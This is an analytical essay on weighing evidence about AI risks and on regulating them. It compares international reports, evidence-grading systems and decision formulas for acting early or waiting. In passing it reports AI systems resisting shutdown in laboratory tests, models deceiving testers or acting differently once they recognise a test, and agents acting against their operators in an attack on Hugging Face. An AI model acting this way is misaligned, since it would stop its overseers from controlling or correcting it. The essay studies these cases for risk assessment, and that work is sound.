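3. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Further suggestions from experts, up to December 2025, added another 31.
4. They extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents and classified them by cause and by type of harm. The second classification has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

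The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 20. An organisation that relied on one framework would therefore probably overlook several kinds of risk. The repository is a useful checklist for finding them.

The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. The number of frameworks that mention a risk is a poor substitute, because it mostly measures what their authors were thinking about. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI agents, yet in July 2026 some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The number of entries is no better a guide, because a framework that divides "privacy" into ten risks contributes ten times as many entries as one that lists it as a single risk.

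The selection rules also affect what is in the list. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English. They also excluded documents about a single sector or type of risk, which are likely to contain the most detailed specialist knowledge. They did not have two people extract and code every risk separately, and they acknowledge that doing so would have reduced errors. Some of the same researchers later asked the 272 experts in their Delphi study to estimate likelihood for the 24 subdomains.

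### The two international reports

Unlike the repository, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 evaluate the evidence they collect.

The UK government commissioned the first series of reports and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. He leads a team of more than 30 writers. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the advisers give only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also review drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. By contrast, Tucker and colleagues point out that governments approve the main summary of each UN climate report line by line.

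In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms. They come from all five UN regions and work in fields from core AI research to ethics. They produced their preliminary report within about three months of their first meeting, after meeting in person for three days and online more than 60 times.

| | AI Risk Repository | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
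|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Ten researchers | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 appointed members |
| Sources | Systematic search and experts' suggestions | Published research, including work without peer review | Published research, with no clear account of how the panel weighed it |
| Disagreement | Collects rival frameworks without judging which is right | Can note dissenting views | States a "broad consensus" |
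| Confidence | Not graded | Ordinary words in the summary | Ordinary words and a list of gaps in the evidence |

The two reports have different rules on disagreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, which sets out the procedures for Bengio's team, requires the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. They should try to reach a consensus, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an official notice about the series, adds that they can record dissenting views. The UN panel also has a mandate to document disagreements, but its report only states that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who objected to what.

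Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for playing down such differences, which are to be expected among 40 experts from many disciplines. Their criticism is fair where the panel's members disagree with each other, but less fair to its treatment of published research. The report sets out some conflicting findings, such as those on employment in the United States and Denmark, and lists questions on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

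The wording of individual claims is a bigger problem for anyone using them in a risk model. The panel writes that studies show AI to be "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A reader cannot tell whether "studies" means trials, benchmarks or expert surveys. The trial with 153 novices, for example, was inconclusive. The summary by Bengio and colleagues is more precise about AI-generated content in crime. It describes the occurrence of harm as well documented but the data on how common and severe it is as limited.

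A risk may be missing from either report because it is outside that report's remit. The UN panel's remit excludes military uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI, dropping topics such as bias, copyright and environmental damage that the 2025 edition had covered. The choice of authors can also affect emphasis. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel's focus on catastrophic risks matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They do not doubt these members' integrity, but without a published method for setting priorities, outsiders cannot check whether the evidence or the membership explains the focus.

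### Three grading systems from other fields

Medicine, cancer research and climate science have formal systems for grading evidence. Each of the three below measures something different.

| System | What it grades | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE, used in medical guidelines | How certain researchers are about the size of an effect | High, moderate, low, very low |
| IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency | How strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer | Carcinogenic, probably, possibly, not classifiable |
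| IPCC, the UN's climate science panel | How much confidence a finding deserves, given the evidence and experts' agreement | Five levels, from very low to very high |

#### GRADE and help for laboratory novices

In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts as "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts as "low". Reviewers then lower the grade for bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, missing publications, or differences between the people and treatments studied and those that matter for the decision. They can raise the grade of an observational study, for example if the effect is very large.

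For example, the trial with 153 novices tested whether language models help novices do the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The certainty of its evidence starts as "high". A reviewer would probably take off one or two levels for imprecision, because so few participants succeeded, and might take off another because developers have since released stronger models. The rating would then be "low" or "very low", which means that researchers know little about the effect, not that the effect is small.

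GRADE works less well for AI because the technology keeps changing. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug as it did forty years ago, so old trials remain relevant. A trial of AI becomes less relevant with each new model, and its grade could fall within months even if nobody found a fault in it. GRADE is also a poor fit for security tests. When an agent took over AISI's simulated company network, there was no control group, but there was no realistic chance that the takeover would have happened without the agent.

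#### IARC and resistance to being shut down

The IARC combines evidence from people, from laboratory animals and from the mechanisms by which a substance could cause cancer. It grades how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, and leaves others to estimate the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in its top group because the evidence is strong for both. But eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 per cent, while smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely.

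The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. An analyst grading the claim that AI systems can resist shutdown could treat laboratory tests like animal studies and events outside the laboratory like evidence from people. If the laboratory evidence is sufficient and the outside evidence inadequate, the analyst would normally grade the claim "possibly" under the IARC's rules. That grade does not measure how often a system would resist or how much damage it would do.

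Testing AI models differs from testing animals in two ways. Researchers can test the same model that people use, which is a much closer match than a rat is to a person. But AI models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which rats do not do. "AI systems" is also too broad a category for this method, because the IARC classifies well-defined exposures, whereas a model's behaviour can change with its instructions and tools.

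#### The IPCC and jobs for young workers

IPCC reports describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and use both to assign a level of confidence. For quantifiable findings, they use a separate probability scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent.

Suppose an IPCC author had to grade the claim that AI has reduced employment among young workers. The UN panel cites US research from 2025 that found a relative decline of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research from the same year that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Because the datasets are large but the results conflict, the author might choose medium evidence, low agreement and low confidence.

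The panel interprets the conflict as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the two results might not conflict. If the Danish figure is an average over all ages, for example, it could hide a decline among young people. Reviewers have to establish that two studies addressed the same question before they grade the agreement between them.

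The IPCC's scale also works best when many lines of evidence are independent. Climate scientists can compare thermometers, ice cores and satellites, whereas AI experts may agree because they have read the same few papers. Readers can mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely". Assessors using the scale would probably assign low confidence to the claim that people will lose control of AI, whether the true probability was 0.1 or 20 per cent.

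### How double counting inflates a probability

Suppose an analyst gives a 5 per cent chance to the claim that a criminal group has a copy of the security firm's agent. Two newspapers then report that it has. Each report is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reporters worked independently, the analyst multiplies her prior odds by both likelihood ratios:

(0.05/0.95) × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.47

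These odds correspond to a probability of 32 per cent. But if the second newspaper only repeated the first, she should multiply by 3 once:

(0.05/0.95) × 3 ≈ 0.16

This gives 14 per cent. The estimate should stay at 14 per cent if five newspapers all rely on the same original source, but an analyst who counted each newspaper as independent would arrive at 93 per cent.

Partly independent sources fall in between. The general rule for sources A and B is

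ratio for both = ratio for A × ratio for B, given that A is already known

If the second reporter spoke to the same police officer but also examined a ransom note, her report might have a ratio of 1.5 once the first is known, which would make the probability 19 per cent. Even a report that only repeats an earlier claim can add a little evidence if the reporter checked the claim first and would have rejected a weak one.

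International reports on AI also share people and sources. Bengio chairs *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the other report. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to Bengio's team. The panel cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* and lists it twice in its references. Both reports cite METR's study of time horizons, which the panel also lists twice, once as a web page and once as a conference paper. The panel does not calculate anything from the number of references, so the duplicates need not have affected its conclusions. But because both reports draw on the same METR study, finding its trend in the second report adds no independent evidence.

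To avoid double counting, analysts can trace each claim to the people who collected the data. For example, AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks from its own tests, so that estimate is partly independent of METR's work. AISI's doubling time for software comes from reanalyzing METR's data, so it adds no new observations.

### Preprints and the cost of waiting for peer review

Of the 74 documents in the AI Risk Repository, 25 are peer-reviewed journal articles and 26 are preprints, which researchers publish before any journal has reviewed them. The rest are conference papers and reports. A rule admitting only journal articles would have excluded two thirds of the collection. The paper that describes the repository first appeared in August 2024, and the same rule would have excluded it until a journal published it in 2026.

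After a meeting of experts in AI and international relations, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, wrote that scientific rigour is a reason to prefer peer-reviewed research, but that insisting on it excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold. The UK government's rules for Bengio's team therefore allow other high-quality sources.

Peer review is only one sign of quality. Analysts can also check for themselves whether the researchers chose their main measure before collecting data, and whether other people can obtain the data and repeat the analysis. A preprint that meets both conditions may deserve more weight than a reviewed article about models that nobody uses any more.

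### Company data and sponsors' interests

The UN panel warns that AI companies largely design the methods for testing their own products, and that government experts mainly receive the results these companies choose to share. The likelihood ratio of a clean result depends on that choice. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent. A pass then has a ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If the company runs three independent versions of the test and publishes only a pass, the ratio falls to

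(1 − 0.1³) / (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 1.5

A published result can be accurate and still be much weaker evidence than it seems. Regulators could restore most of its value by requiring companies to register each test in advance and report every outcome.

Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel, after this warning, relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how it corrects for possible bias. They include in this evidence both benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. The objection is reasonable, but they treat quite different sources alike. The doubling time was measured by METR, which is not a developer, and the panel's chart of benchmark scores uses data compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Readers still need to know who ran each test. Bengio and colleagues make this somewhat easier by marking many AI company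 publications with an asterisk in their reference list.

Sponsors can influence which topics are researched, how studies are designed and whether results are published. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the analysis, and they have published the data. The UN panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of the funding too, along with each member's interests. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations of interests, while the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

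The critics also have connections. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts. Neither connection makes the argument about missing declarations wrong, since anyone can check whether the panel has published them. A sponsor's interest matters more when readers cannot check the result, as with a safety test that only the model's developer can run.

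## Separating speculative risks from urgent ones

After weighing the evidence, analysts still have to decide which risks need attention first. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* called the existential danger from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes both and disputes these dismissals.

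Both pieces treat a speculative risk as one that can wait, but these are separate questions. A risk is speculative if some necessary step on the path to harm has little or no evidence. It is urgent if protection must begin now to be ready before the harm could occur. A risk can be both, either or neither:

| | Every step has good evidence | Some necessary step has little or no evidence |
|---|---|---|
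| Protection must begin now | Criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for money | An AI agent spreads copies of itself that nobody can remove |
| Protection can wait | A clinic's booking system will fail in three years, when a developer retires the AI model behind it | Hackers take over AI-controlled brain implants of a kind that nobody sells yet |

The clinic needs three months to switch to another model, so it has more than two years before it must start switching. Regulators would have to approve the implants before anyone could sell them, which leaves time to add security rules.

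The words "speculative" and "urgent" do not describe how likely or severe a harm is, so an urgent risk can still be too small to justify the cost of protection.

### A procedure for classifying a risk

An analyst can place a risk in the table as follows:

1. Define the harm exactly, including its size.
2. List the steps without which it cannot happen. A step that an attacker could bypass does not belong on the list.
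3. Mark the best evidence for each step: observed on real systems or people, observed only in tests, or supported only by argument.
4. For each protective measure, estimate how long it would take to have it working. This includes the time to pass a law or train staff.
5. Estimate how soon the harm could occur, and calculate the slack:

slack = earliest plausible time until harm − time that protection needs

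One risk can require some measures immediately and others later. Suppose experts think that in one to five years criminals could have AI agents that can destroy a hospital's shared backups. Moving the backups elsewhere takes 18 months, which is six months longer than the earliest estimate, so the hospital should start now. Teaching staff to work on paper takes two months, so that can wait for another ten.

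The calculation uses the early end of the range because a hospital that plans for the middle will be too late about half the time. But almost everything becomes urgent if analysts use the earliest date anyone can imagine. One compromise is the date by which they estimate a 10 per cent chance that the harm will have become possible.

Laws often take the longest to put in place. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect 15 months later, in January 2026. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 13-fold in that time.

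### AI-enabled fraud

The early evidence on AI-enabled fraud consisted mostly of single cases. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) now gives national figures, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

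Criminals have already obtained the tools, deceived real people and received the money, so every necessary step has occurred and the risk is not speculative. It is also urgent because the harm is happening now, and any measure that banks and governments have not yet taken against it is already late.

Estimates of the size of AI-enabled fraud vary widely. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low, since victims may not know that a scam involved AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. That estimate and the federation's estimate for all online crime are both 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figures. The federation thus seems to have assumed that victims under-report AI-enabled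 fraud to the same extent as online crime overall, so its figure contains no new information about AI.

It is less certain whether AI has increased total fraud. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But iTnews reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause unusually large losses with or without AI. Biometric Update's *Sumsub finds deepfake attacks rising as identity fraud declines in Europe* reports that the identity-checking company Sumsub detected 31 per cent more deepfake fraud in 2026, while the overall fraud rate it measured fell from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. Some criminals may have replaced older methods with AI, or Sumsub, which sells fraud detection, may have become better at recognising deepfakes.

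Headlines can hide this uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) cites an estimate of $442 billion in losses across 42 countries, but that figure covers all scams, and the article gives no figure for AI's share.

A bank can act against impersonation scams without knowing how many involve AI. Asking customers to call a relative back on a known number before sending money works against both cloned voices and human impersonators.

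### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because so many countries were about to vote. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

For deepfakes to decide an election, someone has to make a convincing fake, it has to reach many voters before anyone corrects it, and it has to change enough votes to change the winner. The New Hampshire call was evidence for the first two steps. There was almost no evidence for the third, so the risk was speculative. It was also urgent, because any protection had to be ready by fixed election dates.

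The alarm proved exaggerated for that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but researchers at the Alan Turing Institute also found no clear evidence that AI fakes had changed a result in the British, French or European Parliament elections.

The warnings may still have been useful. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and such measures may have prevented some harm. A small effect on votes is also hard to detect, yet it would be enough to decide a very close race. The 2024 elections are good evidence against the claim that deepfakes would decide elections on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about a single close election in 2028.

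### AI help with biological weapons

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing the bill, describes how the evidence changed over the next ten months. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

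These results concern models' knowledge. To cause an epidemic with AI's help, a novice must also get past any safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release something that spreads. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI, though it could not rule out that AI doubled their chance of success.

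The letter correctly said that nobody had recorded mass casualties, but this was weak evidence about models that were improving so quickly. People who inferred an imminent epidemic from a high test score also overlooked the steps that a knowledge test doesn't measure. The risk is still speculative because evidence for the laboratory step is inconclusive.

Work on the slower protections against AI-assisted biological attacks is urgent. A developer needs only weeks or months to add a safeguard to a model it runs on its own computers. But it takes years to pass and enforce laws that make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers, or to stockpile protective equipment. A developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies later, so it has to assess the model's risks before release.

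### Loss of control over agents

For loss of control, the evidence differs greatly between the steps:

| Necessary step | Best evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents act against their operators' wishes | Observed on real systems, most clearly in the attack on Hugging Face |
| People fail to notice in time | Observed on real systems: OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible |
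| Agents resist attempts to stop them | Observed only in laboratory tests |
| Nobody can regain control | Arguments and comparisons with past cases |

In June 2025, the evidence for the first two steps also came mostly from tests. Bommasani and colleagues described models that deceived their testers or recognised that they were being tested, and judged the effects "currently benign". Thirteen months later, agents broke into a company. The 2023 description of the risk as "purely hypothetical" now fits only the last step. OpenAI contained its agents, which is some evidence that people can regain control of systems at that level.

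The timing of these risks is much less certain than for fraud or elections. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts consider them decades away, while others think that harm to whole societies could arise within months. A developer can restrict an agent's internet access in days, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to check which goals a highly capable model is pursuing, and nobody knows how long it will take to find one. Anyone who sees even a modest chance of such models within a few years should therefore class this research as urgent, although the risk remains speculative.

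### The evidence dilemma as an argument

For risks that are both speculative and urgent, governments face the evidence dilemma. Written as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
2. Protection takes longer to prepare than the warning that clear evidence would give.
3. Until clear evidence arrives, nobody can tell whether protection is necessary or which measures would work.

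Acting early and waiting can both turn out badly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives particular weight to the risk of waiting, since its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. The first and third premises fit fraud poorly, because banks can refund many victims and see which measures work. The second fails if a less harmful event gives early enough warning. Another reply to the third is that governments can produce better evidence instead of waiting for it.

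#### Tobacco, fossil fuels and swine flu

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for more evidence have often delayed needed rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Such evidence already existed. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies had also confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly stressing the uncertainty. US cigarette packs had no warning until 1966.

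The debate about fossil fuels resembles the one about AI, because the warnings came from models before anyone could measure the damage. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to warming and possible melting of the ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative in public. As late as 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

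Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from both industries about independent checks, but caution that AI companies may not have the same motives. Many AI companies have asked for transparency and published warnings about their own models, which tobacco companies did not do.

These precedents are also a biased sample, since people remember them because the danger was real. Early action has failed too. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in roughly one in 100,000 recipients. In a less harmful case, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

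#### Critics who fear rules built on conjecture

Critics of early regulation worry about mistakes like the one in 1976. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. If lawmakers guess wrong about a danger, their rule can delay useful products and favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and it may be hard to repeal.

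Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents can create false confidence, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986.

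Casper and colleagues also object to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, because five of them had company ties that the article did not list. The article's website later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the article's argument should be judged on its merits.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The seventeen researchers want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions on developers. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend focusing on marginal risk, but they count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that people can know a nuclear weapon would cause great damage without watching one explode.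 However, that example relies on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

### When to act and when to wait

The choice between acting now and waiting for a clear signal depends on five quantities. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of acting. Let e₀ be the share of the loss that acting now prevents, and e₁ the share that acting after the signal prevents.

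A government that acts now pays C in any case, and suffers the remaining loss if the risk is real:

cost of acting now = C + p(1 − e₀)L

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If it is, the signal arrives and the government pays C then, but prevents less of the loss:

cost of waiting = p[C + (1 − e₁)L]

Acting now is better if its cost is lower, which simplifies to

pL(e₀ − e₁) > (1 − p)C

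The left side is the expected benefit of an early start. The right side is the expected waste, since C is wasted only if the risk is not real.

Suppose p = 2 per cent, L = 1,000, C = 5 and e₀ = 0.6, with L and C in billions of dollars. The right side is 0.98 × 5 = 4.9.

- If late action prevents little (e₁ = 0.2), the left side is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 8, so the government should act now.
- If late action works nearly as well (e₁ = 0.5), the left side is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2, so it should wait.

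Two governments can therefore agree on the probability, the loss and the cost, and still reasonably make opposite choices because they disagree about e₁. In this example, the better choice changes at e₁ ≈ 0.36.

The history of the internet illustrates why late action may work less well. Bommasani and colleagues describe researchers calling for better security in 1976, when the network was still small. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and reached 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Many of the weaknesses persisted because by then people had built so much on the original design.

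The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **A clear signal always comes in time to act.** If there is a 50 per cent chance that the harm arrives without one, an e₁ of 0.5 falls to 0.25, and the government should act now after all.
- **There are no false alarms.** In 1976 the US government acted on a signal and the risk was not real. Someone who waits may therefore waste C too, which makes waiting less attractive than the formula implies.
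- **C includes everything that the measure costs, including lost benefits, and is the same now and later.** If the true cost is 10 instead of 5, the right side rises to 9.8 and the government should wait even with e₁ = 0.2. A critic who thinks that lawmakers underestimate costs by half would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.
- **Someone can estimate p.** With e₁ = 0.2, acting now is better if p is above 1.2 per cent, and with e₁ = 0.5 only if it is above 4.8 per cent. For AI catastrophes, experts' estimates lie on both sides of these values.
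- **Only the average matters.** Many people would pay extra to avoid a loss from which nobody could recover, and for human extinction it is unclear what number L should be.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a UK House of Lords committee that considered fears for human existence exaggerated and prioritized nearer dangers. The committee also noted a lack of early-warning indicators for catastrophic risks. Without such indicators, e₁ in the formula is low, which is a reason to act sooner. This counts against the committee's priorities unless p is very small.

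### Rules that produce evidence

The formula leaves out a third option, which is to pay for better warning. Suppose that e₁ is 0.2, and that a reporting rule costs $1 billion and raises it to 0.5 because the government would notice trouble earlier:

| Option | Expected cost, in billions |
|---|---|
| Act now | 5 + 0.02 × 400 = 13 |
| Wait | 0.02 × (5 + 800) = 16.1 |
| Introduce the reporting rule and wait | 1 + 0.02 × (5 + 500) = 11.1 |

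The reporting rule is the best option here, and would still be the best if it cost $2.8 billion. But it would be a waste if officials could not interpret the reports, because e₁ would then stay at 0.2.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

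One list of 15 process rules includes registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and five in part. The UK and the US each had only one in force, a government institute for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since filled some of the gaps in the US.

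One objection to requiring registration and independent assessments is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments, which need skilled people and access to secret systems. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers had already promised to assess risks voluntarily.

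Companies also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about what it uses. The fear already discourages companies from keeping records of harm, which is a reason to make the reports compulsory.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. In a triggered commitment, a developer or government specifies in advance an observable result, the response to it, and the person who will decide whether it has occurred. For example, a developer could promise to stop outside access to a model within 24 hours if testers find that it can take over a defended hospital network.

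Committing in writing to a response if a specified result occurs reduces the temptation to reinterpret evidence after it arrives. One panel forecast a much higher risk of a major epidemic if AI matched expert virologists, but forecasts did not rise after AI did so. With a written trigger, someone would at least have had to explain why the response was no longer necessary.

The California report describes two kinds of trigger. Google has an alert that comes before its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert, which meant a later version might cross the threshold within months. Anthropic followed a stricter rule for Claude Opus 4, applying safeguards when it could no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. This second kind of trigger prompts action earlier but produces more false alarms.

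An early alert must leave enough time for the response. If protection takes T months to prepare and the measured ability doubles every D months, then

alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−T/D)

If a developer needs six months to prepare (T = 6) and the capability doubles every eight months (D = 8), the alert should come at 59 per cent of the dangerous level. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking skills, then revised it to 4.7 months. At that faster rate, a developer that had kept the alert at 59 per cent would have had only 3.5 months to prepare, so developers should recalculate their triggers whenever the trend changes.

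A commitment to act once a model reaches a certain level of ability, the trigger, fails if testers do not measure the right ability or if the model hides what it can do. Vague wording such as "significant help" lets a company argue that the trigger has not been met. Developers write most of these commitments themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that only time will tell whether developers are held to them. A law that names the trigger and gives an outside body the right to check whether it has been met would be harder to abandon, but also slower to update.

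### Does concern about catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

Critics often say that attention to catastrophic AI risks distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias, about AI's benefits, or nothing at all. All then rated how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

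Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and it stayed higher than concern about catastrophe on most measures. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third, larger experiment.

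The experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger does not simply make people stop worrying about the other. They are much weaker evidence about politics, because a few headlines are very different from years of news coverage. Governments also have limited budgets and parliamentary time, while a person can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

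*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at both institutions and individuals, and finds the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had not fallen, and in some areas it had grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But it might have grown more without that discussion. If spending on research into biased AI rose by 10 per cent, for example, it might otherwise have risen by 30 per cent, and nobody has measured that difference.

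How much the two concerns compete also depends on the policy. An incident-reporting law can reveal both fraud and agents that escape their test environments, so it serves people with either concern. A stockpile of protective equipment does nothing for someone who has lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice, and a government that cannot afford to address both concerns has to choose between them.
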